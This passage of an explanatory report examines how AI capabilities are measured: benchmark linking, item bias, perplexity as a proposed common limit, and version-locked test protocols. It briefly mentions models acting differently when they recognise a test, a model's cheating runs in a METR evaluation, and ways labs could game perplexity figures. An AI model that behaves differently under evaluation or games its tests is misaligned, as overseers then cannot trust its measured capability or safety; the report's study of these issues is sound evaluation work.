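| LLaMA 65B | 109.7 | 101.7–114.1 |
| Falcon 40B | 103.9 | 94.9–110.3 |

The top three models are less than one point apart, and each interval is about six points wide, so their order is very uncertain. Two models with overlapping intervals may still differ. A proper check would need an interval for the difference between their scores, because models scored on many of the same tests share some of the error, as in the paired comparisons of the previous section.

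LLaMA 65B's interval is about twice as wide as Claude Fable 5's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no intervals only because the scale fixes their values. Refitting the index can also change the order of models. Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by two points in Epoch AI's fit to data up to December 2025, but was slightly behind by September 2026.

The formula fits most benchmarks reasonably well. It accounts for an average of 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. But Ho and colleagues used the same scores to estimate the capabilities, so these figures don't show how well the formula would predict new results.

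A better check compares the capability estimates with "time horizons" from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take people. Capability estimates accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Scores on GPQA-Diamond accounted for 75%, and the median for 18 individual benchmarks was 62%. The combined scale therefore seems to measure something that most single benchmarks don't. But newer models tend to do better on both measures, so the correlation would probably be weaker among models released at about the same time.

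### Why Anthropic's version is not comparable

In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic introduced its own version of the index, the Anthropic ECI. It covers about 300 models, most of them from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic fits the public and internal results together, but only a few models and tests connect them. Anthropic warns that its scores are not directly comparable with those of the public index.

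A weak connection between benchmarks can shift many models' estimated scores at once. Suppose a single model links an internal benchmark to the public ones, and its internal score is too high by the equivalent of half a capability unit. The internal benchmark will look half a unit too easy, so every model with results only on that benchmark will be rated half a unit too low.

A stronger connection would reduce this error but would not make the two indices equivalent, because they combine different benchmarks and so measure different mixtures of skills. If they differed only in their units, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do, two models with known values on both would be enough to convert one into the other. Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks its greatest source of uncertainty, because a different reasonable selection could emphasise or play down Mythos Preview's strengths.

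Anthropic also had few benchmarks hard enough for the model. According to Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory*, the information a question provides is the chance of a right answer multiplied by the chance of a wrong one. The result is 0.25 when the chance of success is 50%, but only about 0.05 when it is 95%. A benchmark that a model has almost solved therefore adds little to the estimate of its capability. Benchmarks can also be too hard. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks on which every model does badly.

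### Is one number enough?

The formula assumes that capability has a single dimension, so as long as slopes are positive, it puts two models in the same order on every benchmark. But on MMLU, LLaMA 65B leads Falcon 40B by 6.6 points on HELM and trails it by 3.9 on the old EleutherAI harness. The formula can't reproduce both results, even if an analyst treats the two versions of MMLU as separate benchmarks with their own difficulties and slopes. Linking can therefore adjust for a setup that makes a test harder for every model, but not for one that changes which model is ahead.

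Ho and colleagues found similar exceptions when they compared expected and actual scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than expected on SWE-bench Verified, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models tended to do better than expected and several Claude models did worse. They call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google DeepMind more for tasks with images. They also cite an analysis that found a second dimension, nicknamed "Claudiness", which corresponded to being strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics.

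Measuring several skills separately can help. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a mathematics score of 160 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as the formula predicts for a model with a general score of 160, even if its own general score is 155. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* estimates four skills because it also covers people. Some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for models, so no single order of difficulty suits both.

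The formula also gives each benchmark one difficulty for all models and dates. If later models have seen the questions, or evaluators have switched to a better scaffold, the benchmark has become easier, but the higher scores raise the models' capability estimates instead. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the gap between LLaMA 65B's two MMLU scores would correspond to about 0.6 units of capability, roughly the 0.55 units that Ho and colleagues estimate the best models gain in a year. Results on other benchmarks would reduce such an error in the final estimate.

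Ho and colleagues tested for this problem by estimating capabilities separately from nine recent benchmarks on which major developers had reported scores and ten on which they had not. Estimates from the first set were 0.12 units higher, equivalent to two to three months of progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is some evidence against a large general bias. But with so few benchmarks, the test could easily miss a moderate one, and an average over all models could hide a big advantage for a few developers. Epoch AI mentions some evidence that developers of open models optimise more aggressively for benchmarks. If so, the index would understate the gap between open and closed models.

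It is also unclear whether equal gaps on the scale represent equal improvements. According to Epoch AI, a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has this property. Results from Ho and colleagues give this argument some support. When they replaced their S-shaped curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, the line fitted the data about equally well (an R² of 0.868, compared with 0.864). The two curves convert the same score into different distances on the scale, and the data give little reason to prefer either. This matters less for claims about which model is better than for claims about how much better it is.

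### Questions that favour some models

Psychologists use the term differential item functioning for a question that test-takers of equal overall ability have different chances of answering correctly. To look for it among AI models, an analyst could:

1. Estimate each model's ability from the other questions on the test.
2. Divide the models by some feature of their training, such as the developer or the date.
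3. Compare models of similar ability across the groups, and flag the question if their results differ by more than chance would explain.

Suppose two models both have an ability of 1, and a question has a difficulty of 1. Each model should have a 50% chance of answering correctly. If one developer's models get it right 90% of the time and equally able models from another developer get it right 50% of the time, the question functions differently for the two groups.

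Training history can cause this, for example when one group has memorised the question or practised its format. The advantage on MMLU that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues traced mostly to multiple-choice skill is similar, although they compared models with equal pretraining compute rather than equal ability.

Safeguards can have an even larger effect. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, published by DeepLearning.AI, describes how Claude Fable 5's safeguards disrupted independent tests. The testing firm Vals AI reported that the model refused almost every question on biology and cybersecurity. The firm published one set of scores that counted refusals as failures and another that included answers from Claude Opus 4.8, which takes over when Fable 5 refuses. If refusals count as failures, these questions will look much harder for Fable 5 than for an equally able model without the same safeguards,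 so no single difficulty estimate would be right for both.

A flagged question may still be fair. If a group of models does unusually well on a programming question, the models may have memorised the answer or may just be better at programming. The statistics look the same in both cases, so an analyst has to find out which it is.

Differential item functioning can also miss an advantage that applies to the whole test. If one developer's models have practised every type of question and gained equally on all of them, their estimated ability will be too high, but no single question will stand out, because the method can only reveal effects of training history that vary between questions.

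Another obstacle is that the analysis needs answers to individual questions, which Batzner and colleagues say published results rarely include. They use their shared repository to demonstrate an analysis based on item response theory. Even with more data per model, a developer may have only a few models of similar ability, and these often share training data, so they are not independent examples.

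### Rating the questions instead

Linking estimates a benchmark's difficulty from how models score on it. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) instead rates what each question demands. It introduces 18 rubrics, which cover abilities (such as logical reasoning), areas of knowledge, and other features that make a question harder. Each rubric runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. For example, a question about where someone will look for a marble that another person has secretly moved might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

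Zhou and colleagues used a language model to apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and checked its ratings against people's. They then ran 15 language models on the questions and measured how each model's success changed as a demand increased. This gave each model a profile of 18 abilities. In a simplified example with four abilities, a model with levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 will probably fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the question requires level 4 of the second ability and the model has only level 2.

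| | Linking by Ho and colleagues | General Scales |
|---|---|---|
| Source of difficulty | Models' scores | Ratings of each question |
| Connection between tests | Models that took both | The same rubrics |
| Results needed | Average scores | Individual answers |
| Output for each model | One capability | 18 abilities |

This approach could compare two models that had no questions in common, even if no other model connected their tests. Adding a new model would not change the existing profiles. Zhou and colleagues criticise item response theory because its estimates depend heavily on which systems and benchmarks an analyst includes. They report that their ratings predict success on individual questions better than other methods, especially for new tasks and benchmarks. Predicting these results is a harder test than reproducing average scores on benchmarks already in the data.

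The ratings can be wrong, however, and all 18 scales depend on how the rubrics divide up abilities. The approach also only partly accounts for training history. One rubric rates how unusual a question is, because models are more likely to have seen something similar to a common one. But each question gets the same rating for every model, so the rubric could identify MATH-500 problems as familiar, but not that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorised far more of them than Llama 3.1 8B.

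### Can safety results be linked?

The formula could be adapted to safety by replacing a model's capability with its resistance to attack, and a benchmark's difficulty with the strength of its attacks. This would give every model a resistance score, but the score would be useful only if the tests measured roughly the same thing. In Khan and Hadfield-Menell's study, privacy benchmarks agreed so weakly that combining them could produce a precise-looking average of largely unrelated properties.

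The combined scale might also measure capability, because Ren and colleagues found that some safety scores rise with capability and others fall. For example, a single scale fitted to TruthfulQA and a test of hazardous knowledge would largely rank models by capability, and models higher on the scale would tend to get worse safety scores on the hazardous knowledge test.

Other features of safety tests conflict with the formula even when the tests cover the same harm. One model can be safer than another on a single attempt but less safe after 100. The formula requires both tests to rank the models in the same order. Evaluation awareness could cause differential item functioning if some models recognise a particular test and respond more cautiously to it. The judge can also make different mistakes on different models, and adjusting a test's difficulty would not correct them.

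Linking is more plausible for narrow categories of harm on which benchmarks agree more closely, such as fraud or malware. An evaluator could take one such category, run a varied group of models on every benchmark with the same judge and attempt limit, fit a scale, and check whether it predicts held-out results. The evidence of agreement comes from only 13 models, so it's too early to assume this would work.

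Scores for dangerous capabilities are easier to put on one scale than scores for dispositions, because dangerous capabilities behave more like other capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure how well models can exploit weaknesses in software, into a Cyber ECI. This index can help compare how much damage models could do, but not how often they would agree to help an attacker. Zhou and colleagues suggest that their rubrics could be extended to tendencies that affect safety. Those rubrics would need to rate how strongly a situation tempts or pressures a model to misbehave, which may be harder to judge than how much mathematics a question requires.

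## Could text prediction serve as a common measure of capability?

Linking and question ratings both rely on benchmarks, which quickly become too easy for models. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and requires no tasks, answer keys or judges. He also argued that they should use it to inform shared safety standards.

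Under his proposal, AI labs would adopt "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. No lab would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a specific milestone. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports that his example of a milestone is a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman followed with an essay calling for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) points out that neither essay provides for outside checks.

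### Perplexity and bits per byte

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how perplexity is calculated. The software gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability the model assigned to "chocolate". It does this for every token in the test text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results. This average is the log-perplexity, or loss, and perplexity is e raised to that power. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 25% has a log-perplexity of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were always choosing among four equally likely tokens.

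With logarithms to base 2, the total loss is the number of bits the model would need to encode the text. Dividing this total by the length of the text in bytes, instead of by the number of tokens, gives a measure that doesn't depend on how a model splits text:

**bits per byte = total bits needed to encode the text ÷ number of bytes in the text**

Suppose two models each need 500 bits to encode the same 1,000-byte text.

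| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the text | 250 | 200 |
| Bits per token | 2 | 2.5 |
| Perplexity | 2² = 4 | 2^2.5 ≈ 5.7 |
| Bits per byte | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The models predict the text equally well. Model B has the higher perplexity only because it uses fewer, longer tokens, each harder to predict. The same effect exaggerated Llama-2-7B's lead over OPT-6.7B in Batzner and colleagues' comparison.

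### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI measures log-perplexity on its internal codebase, which it keeps out of training. A member of the GPT-4.5 team, quoted in *GPT 4.5*, called this codebase "a very good held out" because the team knows it isn't public. KIberblick lists the main figures and the abilities that Pachocki associates with them. The perplexities below are calculated from the log-perplexities.

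| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Associated abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | Below 0.8 | Below 2.2 | Large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | 0.76 | 2.1 | Solutions to open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown, but Pachocki expects them to be transformative |

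*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits a line with one bend to OpenAI's data on 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one.

Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's estimates of the acceleration range from about four to ten times, depending on how METR fits the trend. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw suggests an explanation: OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem around March 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the acceleration is partly catching up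 and may not last.

OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer split the test code into 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicted code as well as GPT-4 would score about 0.96 instead of 0.91. Uncorrected figures could therefore understate OpenAI's progress before 2026 and make the later acceleration look sharper than it was. Figures in bits per byte, which don't depend on the tokenizer, would show whether this happened.

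### What a shared test would have to fix

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and published Anthropic's loss curve. Anthropic used its own code as the test text, so its losses can't be compared with OpenAI's. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports Kaplan's view that only the slopes of the two curves can be compared. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026 than before, but that the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's earlier progress was steadier.

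Even slopes are hard to compare across different texts. No model can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows how low the loss on a given text can go. Suppose the lowest possible loss is 0.6 on one lab's code and 0.3 on another's. A fall from 0.8 to 0.7 would remove half of the avoidable loss on the first lab's code and a fifth on the second's.

A common measure would need a shared text that no model had seen in training. Ivanov met this condition for open models by using text newer than all of them. For future models, labs would have to keep a shared text out of their training data for years, or replace it regularly and test some models on both the old and the new text.

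The choice of text also affects the score, because a model best predicts text that resembles its training data. For this reason, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, used ten benchmarks rather than loss on one fixed text to compare small models they had trained on datasets from different years. They found that better data had improved the models' computing efficiency 12-fold since 2019, while better model designs had improved it 3.7-fold. If the same is true of large models, training data is both what differs most between developers and what most distorts a comparison of their models' losses.

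In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured open models on three mixes of text (code, web pages and miscellaneous), each made up of three datasets. Results for the three mixes correlated strongly. Single datasets agreed less consistently, so a broad mix of texts would be a safer choice than one company's code.

A protocol should also fix the context length, because a model predicts better when it has more of the preceding text. Suppose a model's loss is 3 bits on each of the first 100 tokens of any passage and 2 bits on each later token. If the software splits the test text into passages of 1,000 tokens, the average is 2.1 bits and the perplexity is 4.3. With passages of 200 tokens, the average is 2.5 bits and the perplexity is 5.7, although the model and the text are the same. Software can also differ in whether it scores the first token of each passage and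 in how it counts words, so a protocol should specify the code as well as the formula.

Finally, everyone would have to test models at the same stage of training. OpenAI's figures are for base models. Post-training can make a model worse at continuing an arbitrary web page or file of code, so comparing one lab's base model with another's finished product would be misleading. But developers of closed models rarely release the base versions, so outsiders can't run the test without their help.

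### The case for the measure

Perplexity avoids many of the problems with benchmarks. The model doesn't have to produce an answer, so its score can't depend on the scaffold, the answer format, the number of attempts or a judge. Perplexity also has no maximum score for models to reach within months of release, as they did on the coding benchmarks. According to The Rupture Brief, OpenAI has tracked perplexity privately since at least 2019.

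Text prediction may also be a better basis for limits than computing power. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, argues that much of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from using computing power more efficiently. A cap on computing power wouldn't limit those gains, but a cap on perplexity would limit the ones that improve pretraining. Ajeya Cotra of METR, also quoted in the post, calls perplexity "a natural metric to track".

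The link between perplexity and particular abilities is less certain. Pachocki matched abilities to losses after seeing what the models could do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki also doesn't know what to expect between 0.68 and 0.70. No one has shown that anything in particular becomes dangerous at 0.70, so a limit there would be a precaution against unknown abilities.

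Lower perplexity doesn't guarantee better answers either. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* proves mathematically that perplexity can be unsuitable for choosing between models. Suppose one model always gives the correct token a probability of 40% and two wrong tokens 30% each. Its first choice is always right, and its perplexity is 2.5. A second model gives the correct token 90% four times out of five and 10% otherwise. Its perplexity is lower, at 1.7, but its first choice is wrong for a fifth of the tokens.

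### What the loss misses

Kaplan's first objection is that the loss misses much of what makes models capable, because it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. As evidence, he compares the losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. oaoage gives the figures.

| Model | Log-perplexity of the base model | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
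| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their index scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses, but they score 130, 133 and 140. Some of these gains could come from task familiarity, since developers may use reinforcement learning on tasks like those in the index. But perplexity could be a complete measure of capability only if familiarity accounted for nearly all of the 22-point difference, which seems unlikely.

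Pachocki had already acknowledged that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity, and he proposed basing limits on other measurements as well. Kaplan's figures are therefore a strong argument against a limit based on perplexity alone, but a weaker one against what Pachocki proposed.

They may also help explain why capability indices show no acceleration like that in OpenAI's losses. In a research note of 5 December, described by Techkoll, three METR researchers suggest that models differ both in how well they predict the next token and in how well they use many tokens to work through a problem. OpenAI may have improved mainly its models' use of many tokens before 2026 and their next-token prediction more recently, which would explain why the indices rose steadily while the loss did not fall steadily. The researchers present this as a hypothesis,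 and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

Ivanov estimated how much of recent progress a perplexity limit would miss. He took 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and fitted a regression to their scores on the public index:

**capability = a + b × log-perplexity of the base model + c × release date**

He adjusted log-perplexity for differences between tokenizers. The coefficient c, the yearly improvement among models whose base versions predict text equally well, was 6.9 points. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast (95% interval, 35% to 75%).

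If the same held for the leading closed models, a cap on perplexity could slow progress by at most half. Ivanov warns that it may not hold, especially under a cap, because labs would then put more effort into progress that doesn't lower perplexity. The regression covers a period when nobody had a reason to avoid lowering perplexity.

### Gaming the measure

Kaplan's second objection is that labs could change their scores by adjusting how they train a model or format the test. A perplexity limit would give them a reason to make a model look worse than it is, the opposite of the usual worry with benchmarks. Keeping the test text secret would not stop them.

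Ivanov's deliberately silly example is a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any text that contains one, so its perplexity on that text is infinite, however capable it is. More subtly, a lab could reduce every probability by a tenth and spread the remainder over the whole vocabulary. This would raise a log-perplexity of 0.76 to about 0.86 without changing the model's first choice for any token. An inspector with full access could easily spot this trick, but a lab's own report of its model's perplexity would not be enough to enforce a limit.

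Kaplan's third objection is that labs unable to improve pretraining would scale up reinforcement learning instead, which he warns "may be a more dangerous path". According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic's reply raises the further problem that labs could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models. Kaplan would rather combine several measures, which according to oaoage would cover overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

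### Perplexity and safety

Low perplexity does not indicate whether a model will refuse a harmful request, deceive its users or resist an attack. Raschka lists safety, factual accuracy and instruction following among the things that perplexity does not directly measure. This limitation is unavoidable when testing the base model, because developers do most safety training afterwards. Loss on specialised texts, such as virology papers, might reveal hazardous knowledge, but not how readily the finished model would share it.

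Pachocki's proposal treats safety separately, by requiring a lab to reach a monitoring milestone before it crosses a limit. That milestone would need its own test, because perplexity can't measure whether a lab has reached it. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for example, have the same pretraining loss but different safeguards.

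## What would a version-locked common protocol fix in place, and who would run it?

Perplexity can't measure what developers add after pretraining, such as refusals and skill with tools, so comparing finished models still requires tests with tasks and graders. A version-locked protocol identifies the model and every component of such a test by a fixed version. When a component changes, the protocol gets a new version number, so readers can see that new scores may not be comparable with old ones.

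### A manifest for two tests

A manifest lists the version or value of each component. The table gives an example for a coding test and for a safety test on fraud and malware, two topics on which existing benchmarks agree fairly well. Most of the figures are illustrative, but the token limits for the coding test come from Epoch AI's version of SWE-bench Verified. The last column shows what an outside tester can confirm when the model runs on its developer's servers.

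| Field | Coding test | Safety test | Can an outside tester check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Version name, provider, first and last dates of access | The same | No. The provider could change the weights and keep the name |
| System prompt and filters | The tester's prompt, with public safeguards on | The public product's prompt and filters | No. The provider may add hidden instructions or filters |
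| Items | 300 private tasks, edition 1.0 | 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests, edition 1.0 | Yes |
| Scaffold and machine | One release of mini-SWE-agent, fixed memory, no internet | None | Yes |
| Sampling | Highest reasoning setting, recommended temperature | The product's default settings | Partly. The server may ignore a requested setting |
| Budget | 2 million new and 20 million cached tokens per attempt | 4,000 tokens per answer | Partly. Only the provider can count hidden reasoning |
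| Attempts | 5 per task | 100 per harmful request, 10 per harmless one | Yes |
| Grader | Hidden tests, edition 1.0 | An open-weight judge with a fixed prompt, plus people who mark 200 answers per model | Yes |
| Stopping rule | The attempt ends when the agent submits its work or reaches the budget | The tester makes every attempt, even after one succeeds | Yes |
| Failures | Repeat attempts that server errors interrupt, but count the agent's own crashes as failures | Repeat after server errors, and record refusals and filter blocks separately | Partly. A filter block can look like a server error |
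| Analysis plan | Average success rate, with paired errors that allow for tasks from the same project | Rates of harmful answers at 1, 10 and 100 attempts, corrected for the judge's errors on each model, and refusals of harmless requests | Yes |

Each model would make 1,500 attempts at the coding tasks and give 22,000 answers in the safety test. The safety test only repeats the same requests, so it doesn't cover attackers who learn from their failures. A test that covered them would also have to fix the attacking model and its instructions.

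OpenAI runs its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings it offers, to reflect most everyday use, and its capability tests at the highest, to find the upper limit. Both choices are reasonable, but the two sets of scores measure the same model under different conditions. If another company tested safety at the highest setting, its results would not be comparable with OpenAI's.

The rules for handling failures can also affect scores, but readers couldn't tell from a final score which rules were used. Artificial Analysis, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, retries a failed request up to 30 times, reviews any question that still fails and doesn't publish results that persistent failures have distorted. On one of its tests, however, a task that ends in an error scores zero. On another, SciCode, the firm raised the time limit for running a model's code from 60 to 300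 seconds because some correct programs were slow.

The analysis plan needs a version number too. METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake in its estimates of models' time horizons. The correction reduced the estimates for recent models by up to 20% and affected older models less, which changed the gaps between them. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated some of the model's behaviour. A plan could settle in advance what counts as cheating and whether a cheating run scores zero, but testers will still meet unforeseen cases. If they change a rule to handle one, they could report the result under both the original rule and the new one.

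### Checking what runs on someone else's servers

Testers can't check some fields, and better record-keeping can't solve that problem. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that providers may serve a model with a different context length or compressed weights, and that average scores may not reveal this. It advises testers to start with a small set of items and investigate large differences from the developer's figures.

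The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a similar check, which reproduced OpenAI's reported scores for GPT-5.4 with the Codex scaffold. A match is good evidence that the tester's setup works, but weaker evidence about the model, because hidden instructions could affect both scores equally.

Testers could also repeat a few items at the end of the test period, and again from an ordinary customer account after release. A large change in the results would suggest that the provider had altered the model or was treating the tester differently, but a small change would be hard to distinguish from variation between runs.

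Someone inside the company could check much more. For example, they could compute a digital fingerprint of the file that holds the model's weights and confirm that the servers load that file.

### Choosing the comparisons in advance

Ulurmak and Kurban had to estimate many entries in their table. For future comparisons, they call for panels of version-locked models that evaluators measure repeatedly over time. They leave certification and ranking to standardised independent tests.

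Preregistration would make such a panel more trustworthy. The International Network uses this term for documenting, reviewing and approving the experiments and draft reports before the evaluator starts work with the model. For a panel of ten models, this could work as follows:

1. The evaluator names the models and their versions.
2. It publishes the manifest, the planned analysis and an empty table of results.
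3. It runs every test on every model.
4. It fills in the table, and explains any gap or departure from the plan.

With four behavioural tests, the table would have 40 entries, all from direct measurement. A developer could still refuse access, but everyone would see the gap and know why. The evaluator would also have to choose the weights for a composite score before knowing which model each choice would favour.

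The analysis plan alone would improve on common practice. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A panel of ten models would be too small to establish whether more capable models are safer, but repeating the evaluation with new models would gradually add evidence.

### Locking a test that has to change

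Fixed tests become less useful as models improve and questions leak. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study that found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks, meaning that the top models' scores were too close together to distinguish the models well. The saturation rate was 42.9% for benchmarks less than two years old, not much lower than the 54.5% for those more than five years old.

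OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and abandoned it 18 months later. A protocol locked for five years would probably measure very little at the top of the ranking for most of that time. Canada's innovation department (ISED) warns in *What information should AI evaluators share?* that strict rules can also make a test easier to game. It adds that private questions reduce contamination substantially only if evaluators withhold a large share of the test.

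A practical compromise is to lock each edition and replace it on a schedule. The International Network recommends three-part version numbers, in which the first part changes for a significant change in design, the second for an addition or adjustment, and the third for a bug fix. But a small change to the code can change scores a lot, so it would be safer to base the number on the measured effect. A bug fix that changed the gap between two models' scores by more than chance would explain would then count as a new edition.

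The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into one score, has had nine versions in 2026. None of the ten tests in January's version remains unchanged in the current version, 5.0.1.

Treating these versions as one series would lead to the wrong conclusion about progress. Under version 3.0, which ended in December 2025, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro shared the top score of 73, according to AIgazine. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 led version 4.1.1 with 63. The top score was 10 points lower because the later version used harder tests, not because the best models had become worse.

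Storing results from different versions separately is one sensible way to handle this. In his gallery of models, Raschka (2026) marks a model "N/A" if it has no version 5.0 score, even if it has an older one. This prevents false comparisons between versions, though readers can compare fewer models.

### Overlap runs

An overlap run tests the same models on the old and new editions of a test, which shows how much the change of edition affects each model's score. The results can also help link the two scales if the run includes enough models of different abilities.

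Comparing one model's scores across two versions of an index is enough to reveal a change, but not to correct other models' scores for it. lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 61 under version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reports a score of 56 in July, when version 4.1 was current. Subtracting five points from every other model's old score would be a mistake, because the new version replaced some tests and changed the weights.

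METR did a much larger overlap run when it revised its time horizons. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and moved from Vivaria, its own test software, to Inspect, which the UK's AI Security Institute developed. The table gives the task length, in minutes of expert human work, at which METR expects each model to succeed half the time.

| Model | Old edition | New edition | Change |
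|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |

These seven models stayed in the same order, but the distances between them changed. GPT-5's time horizon was 16 times that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 in the old edition and 59 times in the new one. The estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 also fell, from 165 days to 131. These estimates are uncertain, and most of the new ones fall within the old confidence intervals. Even so, the choice of edition affects claims about how much models have improved far more than claims about which model is better.

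METR also ran three models on each set of tasks with each kind of software to separate the effects of its two changes. The results are again in minutes, and those in the last column differ slightly from METR's main estimates.

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
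| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

For o3, changing the software lowered the estimate by 16 minutes on the old tasks and raised it by 3 minutes on the new ones. Much of this could be noise, but in a paired test on the old tasks, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria. METR concluded that most of the overall revision came from the new tasks and random variation, and a relatively small share from the software.

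On 12 February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the scaffold, computing environment and token limits for its version of SWE-bench Verified at the same time, then retested key models. Performance improved significantly, but Epoch's changelog gives no before-and-after figures. Its main graph now omits results from before the upgrade. This prevents bad comparisons, but readers still can't tell how much each change contributed to the improvement.

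### When a model or judge disappears

Overlap runs are possible only while the old models are still available. METR retested only 14 of the 33 models from its old edition, partly because companies had withdrawn some of them. Others would have needed major changes to the scaffold, and some were too far behind the leading models to affect the trend.

Open-weight models are useful for overlap runs because testers can keep copies. A permanent panel of them could take every edition, but they tend to be less capable than the best closed models, so they provide less information about the top of the scale. The panel should therefore also include current closed models, and the run should take place before the old test saturates or leaks. If the old test has leaked, a model's lower score on the new edition could mean either that the new questions are harder or that the model had memorised the old ones.

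The models used as judges can also become unavailable. Artificial Analysis had to replace the graders for two tests in the first half of 2026 because Google had retired the models. For a test that needed a simulated customer, it chose an open Qwen model partly so that the same version would remain available. The safety manifest above specifies an open-weight judge for the same reason, though the best closed judge may be more accurate.

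Replacing a judge is cheaper than replacing a set of tasks, because the new judge can mark answers the tester has already stored. Artificial Analysis regraded every model on the physics test CritPt after the grading improved. Snorkel AI (2026) replaced a single judge with a panel of two on its coding benchmark and found that scores fell by about 4% on average. This average could hide larger changes for some models, so testers should publish the effect on each model.

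### Developers under agreed rules

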